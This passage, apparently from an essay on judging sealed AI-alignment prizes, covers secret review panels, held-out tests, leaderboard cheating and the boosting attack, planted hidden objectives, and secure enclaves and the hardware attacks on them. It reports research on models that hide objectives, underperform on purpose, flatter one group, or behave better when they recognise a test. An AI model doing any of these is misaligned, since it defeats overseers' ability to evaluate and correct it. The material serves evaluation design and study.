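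In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, found a flaw in one of those places. Blaze (2011) explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that a chip began each encrypted exchange by sending a 128-bit field for the police. The field held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the encrypted 80-bit key for that exchange, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from other data to reveal errors. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field, but it could test only the checksum because it did not know the sender's chip key.

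A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A user could have a chip test random fields until one passed, then send that one. The exchange would then have Skipjack's full protection, but the police would find no usable key in the field.

Blaze found the flaw without knowing how Skipjack worked. The NSA had given him a card containing a similar chip to experiment with and had agreed to let him publish his results. NIST (1994) replied that the government had still met its basic objective of secure communication that law enforcement could lawfully tap. The flaw left ordinary users' calls as private as before, but it let anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap do so easily.

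NSA staff briefed the panel on this field in June 1993, but outsiders don't know whether the reviewers noticed the problem. Stewart (1996) was still asking for their final report on a mailing list in September of that year. A sponsor could repeat this mistake by treating approval of one part as approval of the whole. For example, a panel might correctly find the detector's algorithm sound while nobody checks the program that loads the models into it.

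The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) lists the researchers' notes on it, dated from the next day onwards. They wrote the first after "several hours of analysis", they recall in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*. By 2 July they could break a modified version in seconds on a personal computer. That version lacked only three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations, which are simple steps that combine two strings of bits.

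Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 rounds. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) attacked a 31-round version in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*. They started from pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and showed that certain differences can never appear 24 rounds later, whatever the key. If a trial key would produce one of these impossible differences, that key must be wrong. An attacker can rule out about seven-eighths of the keys this way and then try the rest. This takes about 2^78 encryptions, against 2^80 for trying every key, so the attack is about four times faster. It does not extend directly to all 32 rounds.

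The panel's conclusion about the cipher therefore still held. But within a year of declassification, outsiders had learned that the margin against this attack was a single round, which nobody could have guessed from the phrase "no significant risk". The case is weak evidence of how well a secret panel detects flaws, because these attacks revealed none in the full cipher and a careless panel could have reached the same conclusion.

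### The gap in Wiles's proof

Confidential readers found a serious flaw in the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Andrew Wiles, a mathematician at Princeton. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles worked on the proof in secret for seven years. In January 1993 he confided in a colleague, Nick Katz, and gave a lecture course to check the argument without mentioning Fermat. The students could not see what the calculations were for and drifted away until only Katz was left. In the documentary *The Proof*, whose transcript PBS published, Katz recalls that they both missed the flaw.

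Wiles announced his proof that June and sent a 200-page manuscript to a journal. The editor divided it among six reviewers, according to Nautilus, and Katz worked through his section with a French colleague, Luc Illusie. Katz spent July and August reading line by line and emailed Wiles a question once or twice a day. Wiles could answer most of them, but in late August one of his answers did not satisfy the reviewers. He tried again, and by the end of September he realised that a crucial step did not hold.

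Katz missed the flaw during Wiles's lectures and found it only when he read the proof. Wiles set the pace of the lectures, but a reader can stop at any line until he understands it. Judges of a sealed entry should therefore read it themselves, however good the entrant's presentation is. They also need enough time, since Wiles said in NOVA's *Solving Fermat* that even a mathematician would need two or three months of study before the error could be explained to them.

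Wiles and the few people who knew about the gap kept it quiet until late 1993. Other mathematicians asked for the manuscript so they could try to repair the proof, but he refused to release it. He brought in a former student, Richard Taylor, and in September 1994 realized that an approach he had dropped three years earlier would close the gap. A contest that allowed only "yes" or "no" would have rejected him in 1993. The judges of a sealed prize should be able to identify the step that fails and give the entrant time to fix it.

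Wiles's reviewers had an easier task than an alignment panel would. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, and nobody had to ask whether Fermat's theorem was the right theorem to prove. The secrecy was also temporary. Wiles and Taylor published the finished proof in 1995, so mathematicians who doubted the reviewers could check it themselves.

### How often a panel would miss a flaw

Neither case shows how often secret panels miss flaws, but the rate depends on the number of judges, each judge's chance of seeing a flaw, and whether they work independently. Suppose the detector has one serious flaw and each of five judges has a 30% chance of seeing it. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%.

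This assumes that one judge who sees the flaw can stop the award. If the five judges decided by majority vote without conferring, three or more would see the flaw only about 16% of the time, and the entry would otherwise pass. However, a judge who objects should have to show the flaw to the others. If each judge had a 10% chance of imagining a flaw in a sound entry, and any objection counted as a veto, the panel would reject 41% of sound entries.

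The 17% figure also holds only if all five judges read the whole entry. If they divided it, as the journal's editor divided Wiles's manuscript, only one judge might read the part containing a flaw. That judge would miss the flaw 70% of the time, unless having less to read made them much more careful.

Shared training makes it more likely that every judge misses the same flaw. Suppose the judges all learned from the same teachers and papers, and know to look for only half of all possible flaws. Each judge has a 60% chance of seeing any given flaw in that half and would miss all the others. Each still sees 30% of flaws overall, but the chance that all five miss a given flaw is now 0.5 × 0.4^5 + 0.5, or about 51%. The table compares panels of different sizes, and again assumes each judge has an independent 5% chance of leaking the entry.

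| Number of judges | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, if they share a blind spot | At least one leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% | 14% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% | 40% |

More judges of the same kind would increase the risk of a leak and find almost nothing new. A sixth judge with the same training lowers the chance of missing a flaw only from 50.5% to 50.2%, while one from another field, with a 30% chance of seeing either kind of flaw, lowers it to 35%. A large public readership would include many such people from other fields.

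## Tests the entrant has not seen

Judges who share a blind spot will miss the same flaw however long they read an entry, but they may still catch it by running the entry. To test the detector, they could train 40 language models, give some of them a hidden objective, and count how many it classifies correctly. This is a held-out test, meaning that the judges keep the test items from the entrant. The judges don't need to understand the method, and their opinion of it doesn't affect the score, though the score does depend on which models they thought to include.

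### Who writes the items, and when

Withholding the test answers is not enough if entrants can find them elsewhere. Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests, hosted one in which entrants predicted how quickly pets listed on PetFinder.my, a Malaysian adoption site, would find homes. The winning team scored 0.912 out of 1 and took the $10,000 first prize. According to Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, the team had obtained test answers, probably by scraping them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and had encoded them in its program. The team used only some of the answers to keep its score believable, and gave the decoding functions dull names such as "get_dict". Without the answers, the program would have scored about 0.43 and placed around 100th.

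Nobody noticed until nine months later, when Benjamin Minixhofer, a teenager who had come sixth, volunteered to help build the winning programs into the site and found the answers in the code. Kaggle disqualified the team. Minixhofer thought that contests should make all solutions public, but a prize with confidential entries can't do that, so its judges must either read the code themselves or make hidden answers useless.

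Organisers can prevent entrants from using answers they already know by creating the test after entries are final. *Konwinski Prize* (Konwinski, 2024) offered $1 million for the first open-source AI to score 90% on a new version of SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix real problems that users have reported in published software. The original tasks are public, so a model may have been trained on them. In the first round, 616 teams entered, and the organisers began collecting test items only after the deadline, as Konwinski explained in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*.

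The winner solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools*. ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* compares this with the best SWE-bench scores of the time, 75% on an easier version and 34% on the full one. Prior exposure to the tasks may explain only part of the gap, because the contest was aimed at smaller models and the new problems may have been harder. The scores are from 2025 and don't describe current systems.

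The judges would train the models used to test the detector after the entrant has published the commitment, so that a lookup table inside the program could not contain any of them. Several unconnected teams should each make some of the models, since a single team might always plant objectives in the same way. The sponsor should also publish a commitment to the answer key before the program runs, so that nobody can relabel a model afterwards. The entrant also needs protection against an impossible test, so the rules can state the size and type of the test models in advance, and the judges can supply a few practice models in the same format.

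### How much a score proves

Suppose the detector classifies 38 of the 40 models correctly, a score of 95%. It may do worse on the whole population of models that the sponsor cares about, because the 40 may happen to include many easy ones. If the judges drew n models independently from that population, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the score is more than ε away from the true accuracy is at most 2exp(−2ε²n).

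If the judges score k methods on the same items, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large. To find the margin of error, they set 2k·exp(−2ε²n) equal to d, the chance of failure they are willing to accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

For one detector, 40 models and d = 0.05, the margin is the square root of ln(40)/80, or about 0.21. A score of 95% therefore guarantees a true accuracy of only about 74%. The table gives the margin in percentage points for larger contests, again with d = 0.05.

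| Methods scored | 40 models | 400 models | 4,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 27 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |

Scoring 100 methods instead of one makes the margin of error only 50% wider, but halving the margin takes four times as many models. Most machine learning contests have thousands of test items that are easy to collect, such as photographs. Each item used to test the detector is a language model that someone has to train, and a margin of 5 points would take about 740 of them.

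The formula has to cover every possible accuracy, so it is too cautious for scores near 100%. If the detector gets all 40 right, the judges can instead work out the highest failure rate that would still plausibly produce that score. A detector that fails on 7% of models would get 40 in a row right about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

The uncertainty is greater for each of the detector's two error rates. If 20 of the 40 models have a hidden objective, the judges can estimate each rate from only 20 models, and even after a perfect score, either rate could still be as high as 14%. Among 10,000 models of which 100 have a hidden objective, a 14% false positive rate would mean nearly 1,400 false alarms.

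The same arithmetic applies to the pass mark. If the pass mark is 38 out of 40, a detector that is 95% accurate has only a 68% chance of passing, so the test would often reject a true claim. Lowering the mark to 36 raises that chance to 95%, but it also gives a detector that is only 80% accurate about an 8% chance of passing. The sponsor should weigh these risks and set the pass mark before anyone sees a score.

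All these figures assume the items are independent, which is hard to achieve with models. Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with four training recipes, all starting from the same language model. A detector that recognised only one recipe would get 14 models right for a single reason.

### Repeated submissions

The formula also assumes that the entrant chose the method without learning anything from the test. If the judges report each score and allow more attempts, an entrant with no method can score well.

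The entrant submits 100 programs that ignore how the models behave. Each program computes a hash of a model's file and answers yes or no according to a different bit of the hash, which amounts to tossing a coin. The entrant notes which programs got more than half the models right, and writes a final program in which those programs vote on each model. Each of them agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final program will typically be right on about 33 of the 40 test models, but it will be right only half the time on new models.

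Blum and Hardt call this the boosting attack in *The Ladder* (2015). They simulated it on a contest with 4,000 hidden answers that reported scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did. The combined entry's reported score soon became far too good, although the entry did no better than chance on 8,000 other answers. The error in the reported score grew roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden answers, compared with only √((ln k)/n) for submissions fixed in advance.

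More detailed scores reveal the answers faster. Some contests let entrants state how confident they are in each answer and penalise confident mistakes. An entrant can give each item in a small batch a different confidence, so that every combination of true answers would produce a different score, then work out the answers from the score. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill describes using such an attack in the first stage of a cancer-screening contest, where he achieved a perfect score and ranked fourth of 848 without downloading the training data.

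Contests usually respond by limiting submissions. The organisers of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, barred the Chinese company Baidu for twelve months for submitting too often, according to dswalter, in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. Blum and Hardt proposed limiting the feedback instead. Their method, the Ladder, works as follows:

1. The organisers choose a step, say 5 points, and keep a record of the entrant's best score so far.
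2. If a new submission beats the record by more than the step, they report its score, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the new record.
3. Otherwise they report the old record again.

A score between 0 and 100 can rise by 5 points at most 20 times. After every other submission, the entrant learns only that it wasn't a clear improvement. There are therefore relatively few possible histories of feedback, and one could work out in advance what the entrant would submit next after each. The organisers can treat all those potential submissions as one long list fixed before the test, and apply the earlier bound to the whole list. The resulting error grows with the cube root of ln(kn)/n, so extra submissions add very little.

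In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking barely changed. So honest entrants would have lost little, although that contest had shown little overfitting (fitting a method to quirks of the test).

The Ladder's guarantee covers only an entrant's best score, and it weakens if one person enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also needs a large test. For 100 submissions on 40 items, the cube root in its error bound is 0.59, so the guarantee would allow an error of tens of points.

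With so few items, the judges of a sealed prize could report even less, saying only "fail" until an attempt passes and then stopping. Another attempt takes place only if all the earlier ones failed, so the entrant could have written down the whole series at the start. The simple formula then applies with k equal to the number of attempts, and three attempts on 40 models widen the margin only from 21 to 24 points. But if the judges tell the entrant which models defeated the detector, so that the entrant can repair it, they need new models for the next attempt.

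### Publishing only the best score

Entrants can choose which scores to publish, just as they can choose which commitments to open. Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks language models by showing visitors two anonymous replies and asking which is better. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

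To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was noise. A company that could hide the lower score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the site.

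Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit private versions, for example to three at a time. A sealed prize can keep entries secret by publishing only a number and a score for each failed attempt. The rule should also apply to the sponsor, which could otherwise run several tests and report whichever result it preferred.

Companies that ran their Arena models on their own servers also received every question visitors asked those models. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. An entrant who wants secrecy might likewise offer to run the detector on its own server and have the judges send the test models there. This would protect the method but reveal the test to the entrant, who could then examine the models by hand. If the judges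 run the detector themselves, they hold a copy of it, unless they use hardware that hides the detector and the test from whoever operates the machine.

### ARC's 2026 contest

ARC judged its 2022 ELK contest by reading proposals, but in 2026 it used a grading program to allocate most of the prize money. Its White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the contest platform AIcrowd, uses neural networks with random weights. An entrant's program receives the weights and must estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs. The program could run the network on many inputs and take the average, but ARC hopes for methods that work out the answer from the weights, because a dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in a sample, or an AI system may recognise the situations meant to provoke such behaviour.

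The grader runs each program on an isolated computer without network access. It counts the arithmetic operations and compares the program's estimates with averages from a very large sample. In Phase 1 a team could submit 50 times a day, or about 2,200 times in six weeks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a lower limit of ten a day and a closing date of 17 October 2026.

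ARC can allow so many attempts because the public leaderboard doesn't decide the prizes. Each team nominates one final submission, and the grader runs it on new networks generated from a secret number that the organisers haven't used before. A program that fits the quirks of the earlier networks gains no advantage from that. Generating random networks takes little compute, so the organisers can settle a close finish by generating more, whereas judges of the detector would have to do more training runs.

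Automatic grading has still required people to read code. AIcrowd warned entrants that a program could cheat the operation counter, for example by changing its totals in memory. For Phase 2 it banned compiled code, external numerical libraries and anything else that could do arithmetic the counter would miss. Software screens every submission, AI agents may help check the flagged ones, and a person reviews any that remain unresolved. A sealed prize that relies on similar measurements would also need someone trusted to read the code.

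Phase 1 also revealed a gap between the rules and ARC's goal. Most of the best methods were variations on sampling, which the rules allowed but ARC hoped to replace. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 to give other methods a better chance. A larger gap remains, because the contest uses random networks as a first step, while the safety questions concern trained ones.

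The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also gives a discretionary prize, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the prize will go to the method that most improves understanding of the problem. Entrants send a write-up linked to one graded submission, so the judges can compare the explanation with code that has already run. Entrants may post the write-up publicly or email it privately. A private write-up resembles a sealed entry, although ARC doesn't promise in the guidelines to keep it secret.

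Most of the prize money still depends on the score alone, so entrants have little reason to explain their entries. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) cites one participant who examined 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than the participant's own. Nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. The paper concludes that score prizes reward entrants for staying silent, while contribution prizes reward them for publishing.

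### Planted objectives

ARC can calculate the correct answer for a random network, but nobody can calculate whether an ordinary language model has a hidden objective, so researchers plant one. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this. They gave the model to four teams who didn't know what the objective was. Three of the teams found it, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues.

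The experiment shows that people can sometimes find an objective that a model has learned to hide. But it used only one model, so it would count as one item in a test of the detector, however many teams studied it. The same team also cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. In another such game from 2025, teams that could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

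A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Planting usually involves brief extra training on a narrow subject, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that an objective that emerges gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model and harder to detect.

One of their successes illustrates the problem. They had trained a model to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and an AI investigator that could only chat with it rarely discovered this. They then gave the investigator a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples included such users. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how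 the researchers had planted it. A model that developed the same favouritism by accident might never have seen such examples, so it might not produce the clue.

The judges can check for this by adding decoys to the test. They would train some models with the same recipe and amount of data, but on something harmless, such as a preference for talking about gardening. A detector that flags these decoys is responding to the extra training rather than to a hidden objective.

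They should also use several recipes and require a minimum score on each, because the difficulty of an audit depends heavily on the recipe. But splitting the test leaves fewer models per recipe, and a perfect score on ten models is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

The answer key may also be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their original model already had, so an auditor could find a real problem that nobody had planted. If the detector flags a supposedly clean model, the judges can't be sure the flag is wrong. They could ask the panel's critic to investigate such cases, if the rules specify in advance how the result will affect the score.

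Planted cases are still useful because they are the only ones with a known answer. They are probably better for rejecting detectors than for approving them. A detector that misses a crudely planted objective is unlikely to find a subtler one, but a detector that finds every planted objective may depend on traces left by the planting.

### Models that recognise a test

An entrant might instead claim to have a training method that makes models safer. The judges would then have to score how the trained models behave, and a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Using new test items doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise a test by its style.

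Leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, according to research summarised in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found signs of this distinction inside a model by using a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal signals, to separate tests from real use. When the researchers applied such probes to existing tests for deception, the results suggested that models may recognise many of the prompts as tests.

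It is less certain whether this changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, but it includes experiments that tested the effect of changing a model's reasoning. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being in a test made models less likely to take covert actions. Some of the improvement after training against such behaviour may therefore have come from models recognising the test. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that the language model Kimi K2.5 refused more requests on one safety test because it had stated that it was being tested.

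However, the judges can't rely on models to mention that they are being tested. In another experiment covered by the same review, researchers trained models on invented documents about how safety tests work. The models then got better safety scores without mentioning a test.

If the detector works by questioning models, a model that conceals its objective whenever it recognises an audit could defeat it. If the judges' test models never do this, the detector could pass the contest and fail on the models that matter most. The judges should therefore train some of the test models to behave normally whenever a conversation looks like an audit.

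For either kind of entry, the judges can also alter the internal signal that marks a conversation as a test and see whether the score changes. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) did this and changed how often models complied with harmful requests. If a good safety score drops when the judges suppress the signal, the score depended on the model recognising the test. A stable score is weaker evidence, because the model may recognise tests through another signal that the judges haven't found.

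## Running the entry in a secure enclave

If either side runs the test on its own computer, it can see the other side's secret. A secure enclave lets both sides send their secrets to a single machine whose operator can read neither. The machine outputs only the result they agreed to release.

### Keys, measurements and signatures

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the owner of a rented computer could cheat a customer by reading the customer's data, or by running a different program from the one the customer asked for and returning a false result. An enclave guards against the first with encrypted memory and against the second with attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running.

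Attestation depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements and a public key for checking the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the public key, so a customer can tell a genuine chip from a program imitating one. The chip also creates a separate key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave stores in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

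As the software loads, from the firmware up to the application, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control. These hashes are the enclave's measurements, and the chip signs them in a report. The report also contains a random number that the customer has just supplied, so the operator can't pass off an old report as a new one, and a public key that the enclave has just generated. The customer encrypts the data with this key, and only that enclave can decrypt it.

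A measurement is of little use to a customer who doesn't know what it should be. The software's developers therefore publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so anyone who compiles it gets the same file and the same hash. Customers can compile the code themselves or rely on others to do it, since one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. Only the manufacturer can rebuild the chip's firmware, so customers have to trust the manufacturer for that part.

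The customer still has to check what the program does. If the program emails its data to a stranger, the enclave will still correctly attest that it is running that program. Enclaves therefore use a modified operating system with no remote login or other way for an administrator to get in.

### The detector in an enclave

For the prize, the sponsor and the entrant would agree on a short public scoring program. The contest would then go as follows:

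1. Both sides compile the scoring program and note the expected measurements.
2. A host starts the enclave. Each side sends it a random number, receives a signed report, and checks the signature and the measurements.
3. The entrant uploads the encrypted detector and the random number r from the commitment. The judges upload 40 encrypted test models and the answer key.
4. The scoring program checks both uploads against the published commitments and stops if either fails to match.
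5. It runs the detector on each model, without network access, and counts the correct answers.
6. It releases two signed counts, one for the 20 models with a hidden objective and one for the 20 without. Then it shuts down, and the memory key disappears.

This way, the judges learn that the program they tested is the one the entrant committed to, without the escrow agent having to open it.

The judges can't read the detector, so they may worry that it will leak information about their models. Trask and colleagues suggest letting hidden code call only approved functions that can't send data anywhere, such as those that add or multiply arrays of numbers. Software checks this before the code runs. The output is also too small to reveal much about a model. Two counts from 0 to 20 allow only 441 possible results, which is less than nine bits of information, while a test model contains billions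 of numbers.

### Three trials, from GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, rehearsed such a test with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Beers and Toner (2025) describe the exercise in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions. The enclave ran only code that both had approved. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

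But neither side risked a real secret. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. Trask and colleagues say the test used only five rows of it. Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code. The trial showed that a company and a government could agree on what to run, but not that either would trust an enclave with something valuable.

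*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion numerical settings in an Amazon enclave. The model received 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary processor using the same number of cores, and with a graphics processor, the type of chip that usually runs language models. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

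| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, which cost about 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor, although the paper's introduction and conclusion give that figure as 21.7. Most of the extra cost came from not using a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that include one to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

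If the detector needed 100,000 tokens from each of the 40 test models, the enclave would cost $232, which is little compared with a large prize. But a single enclave would take 25 days, compared with five and a half hours on the graphics processor.

The loss of accuracy may matter more. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it to about four bits per number. The compressed model did about as well inside the enclave as outside it, so the compression probably caused much of the loss. A hidden objective might leave only a faint trace in a model's numbers, and judges might erase it by compressing their test models.

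Schnabl and colleagues also designed a way to use a model after it has been audited. The enclave publishes a signed record that ties the audit result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Another enclave can then load only a model whose hash matches the record. A sponsor could use the winning detector for years without reading it, though someone who queried it enough might reconstruct part of the method from the answers.

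Trask and colleagues report a trial that they believe was the first to protect both one organisation's leading proprietary model and another's secret test. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, encrypted the prompts. Its staff later decrypted and graded the model's answers, so the answers left the enclave, not just a score. A second run used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute.

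The paper reports no scores or overhead measurements from these runs. Its figure of less than 5% overhead comes from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, the maker of the graphics processor. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

They also describe several gaps in the protection. Gemini relied on some proprietary code that they could neither open to inspection nor restrict to an approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system's builds because each build used private signing keys. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. The test used only one graphics processor, but the largest models need many.

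Google's part in the verification is the most serious of these for a prize. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In this trial Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the attestation, so AVERI depended heavily on the company it was hiding its prompts from. In the Llama trial, Amazon supplied both the cloud and the enclave technology. A sponsor should choose a host with no stake in the result and have each side verify the attestation for itself.

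### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025 researchers published several attacks that broke enclaves by tampering with the hardware. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes one in which a team placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. The parts cost less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of these were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The attack also undermined Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which relies on an enclave in the main processor.

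A dishonest host with a stolen attestation key could sign a false report that an unprotected computer was an enclave running the agreed program. The entrant and the judges would check the report, find nothing wrong and upload their secrets. The host could then read the detector and the test models and announce any score it liked.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist attackers with physical access, and SC Media reported that neither planned a fix. In 2026 they gave the same answer about a newer attack, which required only brief physical access and a device costing under $200. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, that attack could forge attestation on Intel TDX, the type of enclave used in the Gemini trial.

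After researchers at ETH Zurich forged attestation reports using software alone, AMD acknowledged the flaw and issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A user can refuse to send data to an enclave whose firmware is older than a chosen version, so the contest rules should set a minimum version.

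Another weakness is that a customer can use attestation to check what software one machine is running, then unknowingly send the data to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that a researcher at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection and found that none prevented this.

The manufacturers' reply may satisfy a company that mainly fears remote hackers, but it is less reassuring for a prize, because the host might be the party most tempted to steal the entry. The escrow agent could keep the machine in a guarded room, let both sides inspect it beforehand, and have them bring their encrypted files in person. This would make tampering and diversion much harder, but the entrant would again have to trust the guards and the agent.

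The judges could also repeat the test on enclaves from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because the secret is exposed if any one enclave fails.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger design, which would seal an AI chip and its memory in an enclosure that erases its keys if anyone tries to open it. They would publish the whole design for inspection. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. A sponsor couldn't rely on it for a contest today.

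### The disclosure paradox and an AI judge

The scoring program can run the detector, but a person has to read and assess a written argument. This creates a problem for anyone selling an idea, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described. Buyers won't pay until they know the idea, but once they know it, they no longer need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. After he revealed his clock, officials kept changing the conditions for the reward, and he needed King George III's help to get his money decades later.

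Their solution is for the inventor and the buyer to each send an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent explains the invention in full and the two agents try to agree on a price. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything, including what the buyer's agent learned, which nobody could do with a human judge's memory.

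Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without an enclave, the inventor expects the buyer to take the idea, so the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40, while the buyer gets nothing. With an enclave, their agents can split the extra 60 equally, giving the inventor 70 and the buyer 30. The amount of a prize is fixed, so the agents would only have to agree on whether the entry qualifies.

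Reading the whole entry also helps the buyer ask the right questions. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who wants a forklift and gets proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds on little petrol, but the item is an elephant. The proof was sound, but a buyer who had seen the item would have asked other questions, such as how much water it drinks. Similarly, an AI judge that reads a proposal for safe AI could notice an assumption that nobody had thought to test.

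The proposal also sets a limit on how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. To steal a secret split among enclaves run by different providers, k of the providers must collude. If investigators have a chance p of detecting each provider's breach, and catching one exposes them all, the theft goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^k. Each thief gains a share of the secret's value if it succeeds and pays a penalty C if it fails. The theft is unprofitable as long as the secret is worth no more than

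Φ = k · C · (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With three colluding providers, a penalty of $10 million each and a 50% chance of detecting each breach, the limit is $210 million. With a 1% chance, it falls to about $900,000. One line of the paper's derivation instead uses p^k, the chance of detecting every breach, which would reduce the $210 million to about $4 million. Detection may be unlikely, since the machines compromised in the physical attacks still appeared trustworthy. The formula also includes only the thieves' gain, but a leaked alignment result might harm many other people.

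### Whether an AI judge could be fooled

Stephenson and colleagues allow for agents that make mistakes. The buyer gives its agent a maximum price, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. These limits work well if the errors are random and average out to zero. But an entrant who writes an argument to persuade the judge will try to push every error in the same direction. A maximum price also wouldn't help the sponsor much, because a judge who wrongly accepts an entry pays out the full prize.

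The agents can also misjudge their own situation. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play an inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no enclave, 0.45 when it only claimed there was one, 0.47 when a check also appeared to confirm the claim, and 0.09 when the check failed.

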